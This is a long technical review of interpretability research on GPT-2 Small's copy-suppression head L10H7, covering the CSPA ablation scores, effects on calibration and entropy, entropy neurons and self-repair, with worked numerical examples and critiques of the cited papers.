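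*Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* studies the QK circuit directly. A group that Lee Sharkey led in the winter of 2023–24 trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, one for keys and one for queries, in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the key and query vectors, because much of the variation in those vectors has no effect on attention. They then removed the pairs of query and key features that made no difference, which left between 25,000 and 51,000 of the roughly 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head.

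The study looked at L10H7 and the name-copying head L10H0 on the IOI task. The same pair of features contributed most to both heads' attention to names. The key feature responds to names, and the query feature responds to places where a name could come next, especially after prepositions and conjunctions. Another query feature does the same after titles.

A feature for "a name is likely here" doesn't correspond to the unembedding of any particular name, so it could be part of the perpendicular component. It can't explain the whole component, because such a feature should raise the scores of "Mary" and "John" about equally, while the perpendicular part of the Name Movers' output raises "Mary" above "John". The study didn't compare its features with unembedding directions, so it's unclear how much they overlap with the perpendicular component.

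Another of its findings could be relevant to how strongly the head suppresses tokens. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it, and many heads attend to the marker at the start of the text. The study found a query feature that is active at a large share of positions, and one of its strongest matches was a key feature that responds only to this marker. The researchers suggest that the query feature may work as a signal that turns heads off. If L10H7 uses a signal like this, the strength of its suppression could change even when the earlier layers' prediction stayed the same. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when or how much the head suppresses in different contexts.

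The interpretations are tentative. The researchers warn that it is easy to misinterpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and even easier to misinterpret a pair of features. Between 80% and 95% of the features in their dictionaries stopped activating during training, and they could not make sense of many of the rest.

Other attention heads pose the same difficulty. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". Their method splits the space that queries and keys share into parts with only a few dimensions each. In each part, a high attention score arises when a feature of the query lines up with a feature of the key. They checked the method on a simplified problem before applying it to large language models. A useful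 test for L10H7 would be to remove both names' unembedding directions from the query and check whether one of these parts separates "Mary" from "John".

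## How much of the head's behaviour does copy suppression explain?

L10H7's weights make it tend to attend to tokens the model already predicts and to lower their scores. To measure how much of the head's effect on real text this explains, McDougall and colleagues used a method they call copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). They deleted everything the head writes except the part that counts as copy suppression, then checked how much the model's predictions changed. CSPA would leave the predictions unchanged if the head only suppressed copies, and would change them about as much as removing the head if it did something else entirely.

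### What the ablation keeps

The head's output at each destination is a sum of vectors, one from each source token, and CSPA edits these vectors in two ways.

The OV part changes what the head writes. It takes the vector v from one source token and keeps only the component along that token's own unembedding direction, u. A component that points against u lowers the token's score, so it stays. A component that points along u goes:

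kept part of v = min(0, (v · u) / (u · u)) × u

This reduces a vector of 768 numbers to a single one, which measures how hard the head pushes against the token it attends to.

The QK part of CSPA selects source tokens by their probability of coming next, using the logit lens at the destination. CSPA keeps the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities and mean-ablates the rest.

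In the proverb, CSPA keeps only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the score of "love", and it replaces the vectors from the other words with averages.

### How the score works

McDougall and colleagues compare CSPA with a mean ablation that removes the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average KL divergence, over OpenWebText, between the clean model's predictions and its predictions under CSPA. D_MA is the same average for the mean ablation. A score of 100% means CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% means it changes them as much, by this measure, as mean-ablating the head's direct effect.

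The three-word vocabulary from the proverb shows the arithmetic. Suppose the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, and CSPA preserves only half of that reduction:

| Version of the model | Logit of "love" | p(love) | p(war) | p(peace) | KL divergence from clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0 |
| CSPA | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

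The effect explained is 1 − 0.11/0.45, or about 76%, even though CSPA kept only half of the suppression. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with their square, so an ablation that removes half of the head's change to the logits produces about a quarter of the divergence that removing all of it would. The score is therefore closer to the share of variance a statistical model explains than to the share of the head's change to the logits that CSPA reproduces.

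On real text, McDougall and colleagues average each KL divergence over the whole dataset before dividing, so the score depends mostly on completions where the head changes the predictions a lot.

### The result

CSPA explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect. When McDougall and colleagues applied each part of the ablation alone, the OV part explained 81.1% and the QK part explained 95.2%.

The OV part of CSPA loses 18.9 points on its own and the QK part loses 4.8, which add up to slightly more than the 23.1 lost with both together. About four fifths of what CSPA misses therefore comes from restricting what the head writes. Related word forms probably explain some of this. When the head suppresses "prison" by attending to "prisons", the OV part keeps only the output that lowers the score of "prisons". That output lowers the score of "prison" too, but by less than the head's full output does.

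A reader of *All's Fair in Love and Love* suggested splitting tokens into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether the head suppresses the same features it uses to match words. If the head suppresses a feature that many words share, projecting its output onto one word's unembedding will always miss part of its effect.

McDougall and colleagues also sorted the completions into 100 equal-sized groups by how much the mean ablation changed the predictions. CSPA explained more of the effect where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% in the top group compared with 76.9% overall.

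*All's Fair in Love and Love* attributes the 76.9% figure to both of GPT-2 Small's negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, but the original paper reports it only for L10H7.

The paper's central claim is that "at least 76.9%" of the head's role on its training text is copy suppression. The figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low, so "at least" is unwarranted. CSPA deletes some real suppression, as with "prison", which lowers the figure. But it also keeps any push the head makes against a highly ranked source token, even one that has nothing to do with the prediction, and this can raise the figure.

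### What the baseline leaves out

Both D_CSPA and D_MA concern the direct effect only. L10H7 also changes what the later components do, and neither ablation touches that influence.

Most of L10H7's benefit to the loss comes through its direct path, but its indirect paths seem to change the model's predictions about as much as the direct path does. If so, a full account of the head's influence would also have to explain these indirect effects, which CSPA doesn't measure. Some of them may result from the suppression itself, because L11H10 responds to whether L10H7 has already lowered a prediction. The path through L11H10 accounts for up to half of the indirect effect on the loss. But it explains little of the change in predictions, since the KL divergence barely changed when McDougall and colleagues left that path out of the ablation.

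The KL divergences are also small. In McDougall and colleagues' chart of the paths, the KL divergence for the direct path is about 0.003, which would make D_CSPA roughly 0.0007.

### Measuring by loss instead

McDougall and colleagues also ran the same comparison on the loss instead of the KL divergence, and got two quite different answers.

CSPA recovers 82% of the head's effect measured by the net change in loss, where increases and decreases cancel. It recovers only 45% when the effect is measured by the absolute change in loss on each completion, which prevents this cancelling.

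Both numbers can be true because L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps. In the earlier invented example, removing the head raises the loss by 0.12 on half of the completions and lowers it by 0.10 on the other half. Suppose CSPA raises the loss by 0.062 on the first half and lowers it by 0.058 on the second.

| Measure | Mean ablation | CSPA | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average net change in loss | 0.010 | 0.002 | 80% |
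| Average absolute change in loss | 0.110 | 0.060 | 45% |

The 82% shows that CSPA roughly preserves the head's average benefit. It is weak evidence that CSPA reproduces the head's effect on any particular prediction, because CSPA misses more than half of the change on each completion.

McDougall and colleagues think the 45% comes mostly from the many completions where the head matters little. On the completions where the head changes the loss most, in either direction, CSPA recovers 73.3%. They also point out that KL divergence hardly registers some effects. If the head lowers the probability of the correct next word from 0.0010 to 0.0008, the loss rises by 0.22, but the KL divergence barely moves because both probabilities are tiny. The QK part of CSPA tends to delete effects like this because it keeps only the source tokens that the model ranks highly. Under CSPA, completions with almost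 no KL divergence but a noticeable change in loss are more common than the reverse.

Much of the gap between 76.9% and 45% may arise because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. CSPA leaves 23.1% of the divergence, and the square root of 0.231 is 0.48. If CSPA's errors are spread over completions in about the same way as those of the full ablation, they should be about 48% as large. An absolute measure would then give about 52% explained, not far from the 45% McDougall and colleagues found. If this is right, the two scores describe the same ablation on different scales, and 45% is the better guide to a single completion.

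### Other heads score well too

A measure of copy suppression should give low scores to heads that don't do it. McDougall and colleagues ran CSPA on every head in layers 9 to 11, where most heads have a sizable direct effect. One version kept only the negative components, as before, and another also kept the positive ones. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50%.

Some of these high scores are easy to explain in the version that keeps both signs. A late copying head often attends to a word that earlier layers already predict, and raises that word's score. The QK part keeps the word because it ranks high among the model's predictions, and the OV part keeps the head's effect on its score because that effect lies along the word's unembedding. The copying head therefore scores high for much the same reasons as L10H7.

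L10H7's score of 76.9% is less impressive if ordinary late heads also score well. If a typical one scored 50%, L10H7 would still have a clear lead, but it would have closed a little over half of the gap between that score and 100%.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, illustrates why such comparisons matter, also in GPT-2 Small. The model sees four random words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads one at a time, picked the five with the largest effect on half of the examples, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the fourth word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads picked at random and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

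Huang showed that the five heads mattered, but couldn't show that they mattered for copying in particular. The heads also had a large effect on an unrelated arithmetic task, and the difference between their effects on the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.078). A larger run gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274).

McDougall and colleagues' comparison with the neighboring heads partly provides such a control. CSPA also avoids an error that Huang found in existing code. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before adding them to the residual stream, so zeroing a slice of the mixed output removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The effects Huang measured with this shortcut had almost no correlation (0.057) with the correct ones. CSPA avoids the error because it needs the separate vector that one head takes from each source token,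 which a slice of the mixed output can't supply.

### Rebuilding the attention

The QK part of CSPA deletes the vectors from most source tokens and leaves the rest at the strength they had in the real model. If L10H7 gives "Beijing" 60% of its attention, CSPA keeps that 60% unchanged when "Beijing" ranks high among the predicted tokens, and otherwise deletes the vector from "Beijing".

The filter is also loose. It keeps the top 5% of tokens by rank, with no minimum probability, so some tokens pass at every position, even where the model gives every earlier word a low probability of returning. A head that attends to likely words for a reason other than copy suppression would also pass.

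In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), one head in a toy transformer trained to sort lists copies tokens, and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output, so its attention can't depend on what the copying head predicted. L10H7, in contrast, has access to earlier predictions, and adding more of a Name Mover's output to its query raises its attention to the name. But the QK filter's 95.2% doesn't by itself show that the predictions drive the attention.

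McDougall and colleagues therefore ran a much stricter test that required reproducing the attention weights. For each source token, they recomputed the attention score using only the part of the destination's residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. The scores for "love" and "fair" then depend only on how strongly the model predicts each word. They did not change the vectors that the head writes.

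This simple version recovers only 25% of the KL divergence. The real head attends most to a capitalized word nine times as often as the simple version does, so the simple version misses many cases involving names.

They then projected onto the space spanned by the token's related forms instead of onto one unembedding direction, so a prediction of "prison" could draw attention to "prisons". They also learned a scale and a bias for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in all, and applied them to that token's attention score. On text they had not used for the learning, the score rose to 61%.

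| Test | Attention weights | What the head writes | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV part only | real | push against the source token only | 81.1% |
| QK part only | real, for the 5% most predicted source tokens | real | 95.2% |
| CSPA (both parts) | real, for the 5% most predicted source tokens | push against the source token only | 76.9% |
| Rebuilt attention, simple | computed from one unembedding direction per token | real | 25% |
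| Rebuilt attention, improved | related forms added, with a learned scale and bias per token | real | 61% |

The most informative comparison in the table is between 95.2% and 25%, because both tests concern where the head attends. Nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from tokens that the model ranks highly, but the strength of a prediction along the token's unembedding direction is a poor guide to how much attention the token gets.

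The rise from 25% to 61% is also hard to attribute entirely to copy suppression. Adding related forms fits the account well, since the head often suppresses them. But the bias raises or lowers a token's attention whatever the model predicts, so it would also capture any tendency of L10H7 to attend to some names whenever they appear. McDougall and colleagues report only the combined score, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

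A complete account of the head would have to both rebuild its attention and restrict what it writes, and none of these tests does both. If the losses added up, as they nearly do in CSPA, a test that combined the two would recover about 42%.

### The remaining failures

McDougall and colleagues write that the score of 61% "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions." But they qualify this after examining the 57 completions, out of 6,000, where the improved version still differed from the real model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalized word, which is far more often than capitalized words occur in ordinary text. They therefore suggest that the rebuilt attention missed real cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head was doing a different job.

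These 57 completions together contribute at least 0.00095 to the average KL divergence. If deleting the head's direct effect gives an average of about 0.003 on this sample, as it does on the chart of paths, the missing 39% is about 0.0012. The 57 completions, fewer than 1% of the sample, would then account for at least three quarters of the shortfall.

This interpretation is plausible because names recur within an article, earlier layers copy them, and GPT-2 often splits them into several tokens, which makes it hard to match a prediction to a single unembedding direction. In the IOI task, L10H7 also responds to a part of the Name Movers' output that doesn't lie along the name's unembedding, so a method that uses only unembeddings will probably miss names.

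But the evidence also allows other readings. The failures should be compared with L10H7's behavior on all completions, not with the frequency of capitalized words in English, because the head may favor capitalized words in general. If it attended most to one in 60% of all completions, finding 39 out of 57 (68%) among the failures would be unremarkable. The failures also remained after related forms and a bias for each token were added, which should have fixed the simplest mismatches. A separate function involving names would produce the same pattern, and the 18 cases without a capitalized word need another explanation.

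A more direct check would apply the logit lens just before L10H7 in each of the 57 completions. If some form of the capitalized word is already among the top predictions, the case is copy suppression that the projection failed to detect. If not, the head is attending to the word for another reason. McDougall and colleagues applied a similar check to the completions where the head helps most, but they don't report one for the failures.

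### When the head acts, and how strongly

Neither CSPA nor the weights predict how strongly L10H7 will act on a given passage. Suppose the earlier layers give "Beijing" the same probability in two articles, but the head gives the word 10% of its attention in one and 60% in the other. The suppression would be about six times as strong in the second. CSPA could still score perfectly on both, because it uses the model's own attention values.

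McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *All's Fair in Love and Love* adds that the description of the head is "not perfect". Their account is closer to a rule about the direction of the head's effect. When L10H7 has a large effect, it is usually lowering the score of a word that the model was about to copy. This rule is useful for interpreting an ablation after the fact, but much less useful for predicting whether the head will suppress a correct name.

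### Checks by other researchers

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have recomputed the 76.9%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a reproducibility study covering McDougall and colleagues' work and two related papers, examines the strength of attention heads, why they suppress, and whether the pattern varies by subject, but not what share of L10H7's behavior the account covers. Dahiya and Blondin select suppressing heads in newer models by how much a mean ablation weakens the preference for the right name, which ranks the heads but doesn't measure that share either.

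The most detailed criticism is Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that grades interpretability findings against a checklist. It rates the evidence as "causally suggestive" and notes that the conditions under which the head suppresses a copy or allows it have not been mapped. It also raises the possibility that the head corrects predictions more broadly, with copy suppression as one result.

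McDougall and colleagues looked at models other than GPT-2 Small, although the page states that researchers have tested only that one. They also measured how a stronger copying signal affects attention in the IOI task, although the page lists the signal's effect as unmeasured. The page is right that the figures have no confidence intervals. A small number of completions dominate the score, so a different sample of web text could change it noticeably. McDougall and colleagues also report CSPA with only one cutoff, the top 5% of source tokens, so it is unclear how far the 76.9% would fall if the filter kept only the top 1%.

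## Do these heads make the model better calibrated?

McDougall and colleagues claim that L10H7 does more than slightly lower the loss. They write in their abstract that suppressing copies "improves overall model calibration", and they give the supporting measurements in an appendix.

When a well-calibrated model gives a token a probability of 70%, that token comes next about 70% of the time. If it comes next only half the time, the model is overconfident, and if it comes next 90% of the time, the model is underconfident.

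### Calibration and entropy

Researchers check this with a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. They group a model's predictions by probability and plot the share in each group that came true. A perfectly calibrated model's curve runs along the diagonal, and an overconfident model's top predictions fall below it. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, also reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

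ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average probability|

Suppose a model makes half of its predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half with 30% confidence and gets 30% of them right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, regardless of which token comes next:

entropy = − sum over tokens of p(token) × ln p(token)

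Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example with "love", "war" and "peace", lowering the logit of "love" by 2 raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83. Lowering it by 4 would reduce the entropy to 0.52, because "war" would then have 84% of the probability. Suppression therefore raises entropy only while it evens out the probabilities of the leading candidates.

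Higher entropy improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), which mainly studies errors that build up over long generated texts, defines a model's entropy calibration error as its entropy minus its log loss. Entropy is the average loss a model would have if its probabilities were correct, so an overconfident model's loss is higher than its entropy.

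Suppose that "love" really comes next 30% of the time in situations like the proverb, and that "war" and "peace" divide the rest in the ratio the model gives them. Suppression then raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83 and lowers the average loss from 1.22 to 0.87, which narrows the gap between them from 0.50 to 0.04.

### When lowering a score pays

The same example shows where the 47% threshold for "love" comes from. Let p be the probability that the earlier layers gave the copied token, q the share of such cases in which it really comes next, and d the amount by which the head lowers its logit. The softmax total then shrinks by the factor

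F = 1 − p + p × e^(−d)

If some other token comes next, its probability has risen by the factor 1/F, so the loss falls by −ln F. If the copied token comes next, its logit has dropped by d and the total has shrunk, so the loss rises by d + ln F. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives a short formula:

average change in loss = q × d + ln F

Suppression lowers the expected loss when this is negative, that is, when q is below −ln F / d. For "love", p is 0.705 and d is 2, so F is 0.39, −ln F is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.47.

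The threshold depends heavily on how confident the earlier layers were. For a reduction of 2:

| Probability before suppression | Probability after | Suppression pays if the token is right less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 9% of the time |
| 50% | 12% | 28% |
| 71% | 24% | 47% |
| 90% | 55% | 75% |
| 99% | 93% | 97% |

When these heads lower the score of a token predicted at 99%, the change helps if the prediction is even slightly overconfident. For a token predicted at 20%, it helps only if such predictions are right less than 10% of the time. McDougall and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. Raising a token from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009 if the token is right and raises it by 2.3 if it is wrong. They suggest this as one possible reason such heads form.

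L10H7's attention partly fits this arithmetic. The head attends more to a token when the earlier layers predict it more strongly, so it lowers the token's score most when doing so is most likely to help.

Whether the push lowers the average loss also depends on its size. The threshold is always below p but approaches it as the push gets smaller, so a reduction of 0.5 lowers the loss whenever "love" is right less than 65% of the time. The best push lowers the token's probability exactly to q, which makes the model calibrated for these cases. If "love" were right half the time, that would take a reduction of 0.87, while a reduction of 2 would lower the probability too far and raise the average loss by 0.06.

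### Measurements on GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each head directly contributes to entropy by computing the entropy of the model's final prediction before and after subtracting the head's output from the final logits. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of heads that copy or otherwise favor particular tokens. L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head. L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

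Subtracting a head's whole output is zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues found noisy. Some of each entropy change could therefore come from removing output that the head writes regardless of the text, but this seems unlikely to explain why the head with the clearest suppression mechanism has the largest effect.

The second measurement concerns calibration itself. McDougall and colleagues wanted a number with a sign, so that it would separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which ECE doesn't do. They subtracted the perfect calibration curve from the model's curve and compared what was left with the same difference for a fully overconfident model, one that only ever makes predictions with complete certainty. They describe the comparison as a normalized inner product. A formula that fits their description is

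overconfidence = ∫ g(p) h(p) dp / ∫ h(p)² dp

where g is the model's gap from perfect calibration at each probability p, and h is the fully overconfident model's gap. The result is 1 if the two gaps are the same and 0 if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The researchers draw the fully overconfident curve but give no equation for it. As an example, suppose the curve is flat at 50%, meaning that predictions are right half the time whatever probability the model gives them. At probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, h is then 0.3, 0 and −0.3. If a model is right 26%, 50% and 74% of the time at those probabilities, its gaps are 0.06, 0 and −0.06, and its overconfidence is 0.2.

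Errors can cancel in such a metric. If the model were right 86% of the time at the top level instead of 74%, its gaps would be 0.06, 0 and 0.06. It would score 0, the same as a perfectly calibrated model, although its ECE would be 0.04 if the three levels were equally common. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than a low ECE.

McDougall and colleagues ablated a head's direct effect, measured the change in the overconfidence metric, and reversed the sign to get the head's contribution. By this measure, L10H7 lowers overconfidence the most, L11H10 and L8H10 also lower it, and most heads raise it.

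L8H10 doesn't fit the other two well. McDougall and colleagues call it a negative head in this appendix, but in the IOI task it is one of the heads that steer the Name Movers. Its direct effect harms most completions but lowers the average loss. A component that spreads probability more evenly would do the same, because it would slightly raise the loss on many correct predictions and greatly lower it on a few confident mistakes. An effect on calibration is therefore not a sure sign of copy suppression.

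### A contradiction in both versions of the paper

McDougall and colleagues write in the text of both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 published version that GPT-2 Small goes from overconfident to underconfident when they remove L10H7's direct effect. But in the caption of the accompanying figure, they write that L10H7 decreases overconfidence. These claims can't both be true, because if the head decreases overconfidence, removing its direct effect should make the model more overconfident.

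The caption is much more likely to be right. It agrees with the paper's abstract, the entropy measurement and the mechanism, since L10H7 lowers the scores of tokens that the model was about to predict. The same appendix also suggests that negative heads might reduce the model's overconfidence, which makes no sense if removing one makes the model underconfident.

The sentence may come from misreading the reversed sign. The figure shows each head's contribution as a percentage of the model's original overconfidence, on a color scale from −100% to 100%. A value near −100% for L10H7 would mean that removing the head roughly doubles the overconfidence. Without the reversal, the same value would look as if removing the head eliminates the overconfidence, and a value below −100% would look like underconfidence. Alternatively, the researchers may have meant the opposite of what they wrote, namely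 that adding the head takes the model from overconfident to underconfident.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* doesn't mention calibration, so it doesn't settle whether these heads improve it. The direction of L10H7's effect and its rank among the heads are fairly reliable, because several parts of the paper agree on them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the figure shows it only as a color. The claim that a single head switches GPT-2 Small between overconfidence and underconfidence can't be relied on until someone repeats the measurement.

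### Calibration or copying?

McDougall and colleagues caution that the calibration result may be "merely incidental" to why the heads form. They argue that if the heads form to suppress early, naive copying, "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads".

Suppose a head lowers a copied token's score by the same amount every time the earlier layers give that token a 71% probability. This can reduce the average loss only if the token is right less than 71% of the time, which means the earlier layers' predictions were overconfident. The lower loss and the better calibration are then largely the same finding, so the calibration measurement adds little independent evidence about what the head does.

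The head can also lower the loss when there is no overconfidence to correct. Suppose the tokens that the model is about to copy with 71% probability are right 71% of the time, but the head mostly suppresses the wrong ones. The loss falls because the head helps the model tell good copies from bad ones. L10H7 might do some of this, since its query depends on more than the strength of the prediction. Forecasters routinely split a score into one part for calibration and another for discrimination. The same split would show which kind of benefit L10H7 provides, but McDougall and colleagues don't report one.

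The head also has a narrow reach for a general calibrator, because it can attend only to tokens already in the text and so can't directly lower a confident wrong guess that isn't among them. A useful test would be to draw separate calibration curves for predictions that repeat a token from the text and for those that don't. If removing L10H7 changed only the curve for repeated tokens, its effect on calibration would be a consequence of copy suppression, and "calibration head" would be a misleading name.

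Training gives another reason for caution. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that training on next-token loss should make models calibrated whenever the correction they need is easy to learn, because correcting errors in the probabilities lowers the loss. The whole network adjusts together during training, so removing almost any influential component afterward will shift the model's calibration in one direction or the other. Most of GPT-2 Small's heads do change the overconfidence metric.

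### Neurons that lower confidence

Other parts of GPT-2 Small besides L10H7 also make its predictions less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of neuron in the last MLP layer, neither of which needs attention to a particular word.

Entropy neurons, the first kind, have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This is odd because training penalizes large weights and should shrink any that do nothing useful. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons act through the rescaling just before the unembedding, where GPT-2 divides the final state by a measure of its size. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions, which makes the final state larger without favoring any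 token, so the division shrinks every logit.

In the proverb example, halving all the scores has a very different result from lowering "love":

| Version | Scores for love, war, peace | p(love) | p(war) | p(peace) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| "Love" lowered by 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| All scores halved | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

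Halving the logits raises the entropy more than copy suppression does but leaves "love" as the most likely token. If "war" comes next, the loss falls from 1.35 to 1.10, compared with 0.41 after copy suppression. If "love" comes next, the loss rises from 0.35 to only 0.60, compared with 1.41. The entropy neuron therefore adds less loss when the original prediction is right, but it can't correct the prediction when it is wrong.

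Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by mean-ablating neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the rescaling factor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, it was much smaller with the factor fixed, so most of it came through the rescaling. They found such neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B, but the share of the effect that came through the rescaling varied from around 80% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 to around 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

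The second kind, token frequency neurons, shifts each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the plain frequency of words in its training text. One neuron in that model pushes predictions toward those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model already overpredicts common tokens.

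### Two ways of restraining a copy

Entropy neurons also respond to copying. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. In the second half, where the model can copy what comes next, its entropy and loss both dropped, and neuron 2378 in layer 11 became much more active. When the researchers capped the neuron at its average activity from the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%.

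The signal seems to come from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the score of the token that followed it. Ablating one of them, L5H1, sharply reduced the neuron's activity, and ablating two more brought it close to its level on text without repeats.

GPT-2 Small therefore has at least two components that make it less confident when copying. L10H7 lowers the score of the particular token that the model is about to copy, and neuron 2378 shrinks all the scores when induction heads are active. Both increase the loss when the copy is right. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss on confident correct predictions and prevented large losses on confident wrong ones. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. L10H7 would have helped little there unless the wrong guess,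 or some form of it, had already appeared in the text.

Nobody seems to have measured how much L10H7 and neuron 2378, one layer later, overlap. A simple experiment would ablate L10H7 and record whether the neuron becomes more active. Late MLP layers that lower the top prediction complicate this test, because they can also make up for a missing head.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts make a false statement and then repeat it without the answer, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They mean-ablated the entropy neurons and checked whether the model switched to the false answer.

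The effects are small. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. The same switch occurred in 6.2% of such answers for Llama-3-8B and 3.3% for GPT-2. But where Phi-1.5 had answered from its own knowledge, only 0.4% of answers switched to the prompt's, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons are "responsible for suppressing context copying across a range of LLMs", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

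Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring token, and dividing every logit by the same factor can't change which token that is. To cause the switches, the neurons must have affected some tokens more than others, through the part of their output that doesn't go through the rescaling.

### Confidence in later work

Entropy neurons explain only part of a model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without the rescaling step. Ablating three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. By comparison, removing L10H7's direct path raised GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.3%, although the models and texts differ. Ablating the three neurons in the retrained GPT-2 Medium had almost no effect, as the rescaling account predicts. But the retrained model was still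 overconfident, and the neurons' missing effect couldn't explain all of that overconfidence.

These neurons also don't explain how training a model into an assistant changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions largely overlap and have similar properties. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that reinforcement learning can break calibration, because its argument for why models are calibrated relies on the next-token loss. GPT-2 Small had no post-training, so its heads and neurons are a poor guide to how confident a 2026 chat model will be.

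Joshi and colleagues studied whole layers instead of single components, applying the logit lens after each layer of four larger models answering multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions rose from layer 22 and leveled off around layer 26, while the calibration error kept rising until layer 28 and then fell. They call this last stage a confidence correction phase. It resembles L10H7 in that a late layer reduces confidence that earlier layers built up, but they didn't trace it to particular heads. They also found a direction in the residual stream that improves calibration without lowering accuracy, and they conclude that calibration depends on many layers.

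Two studies from 2026 change attention heads to reduce overconfidence. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) selects heads by their role in confident errors and intervenes on them, which lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on five multiple-choice benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) addresses the confidence a model states in its mathematical answers. It uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal state how likely a confident answer is to be wrong, then scales down later heads in proportion to that estimate.

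Both results show that heads affect confidence in newer models, but neither depends on those heads suppressing copies. The second is also about the confidence a model states in words, which need not match its next-token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this distinction for entropy neurons, treating them as evidence about calibration at the output but not about how a model arrives at a stated confidence. The same limit applies to L10H7, because its measured effect is on next-token probabilities.

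## What happens when the heads that copy are removed?

L10H7 lowers a word's score mainly where the earlier layers are already predicting that word, so removing a head that did the copying also changes L10H7's output.

In the proverb, suppose that a copying head supplies 3 of the 4 points that the earlier layers give "love", and that L10H7 then subtracts 2, leaving a final score of 2. Without the copying head, "love" reaches L10H7 with a score of only 1. L10H7 then has no strong prediction to attend to and subtracts nothing, so the final score is 1. Removing the copying head therefore lowers the final score by only 1 point, even though the head had added 3.

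L10H7 offset two thirds of the damage by suppressing the token less when the prediction was weaker. Any component that lowers strong predictions more than weak ones will have this effect. Researchers use the term self-repair when later components offset the removal of an earlier one. Copy suppression does this without a mechanism dedicated to repair, since L10H7 doesn't duplicate the missing head's work or need to detect its removal.

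### How to measure the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair by comparing what a head adds to a token's logit directly with what happens to that logit when the head is gone and the later components are free to respond:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

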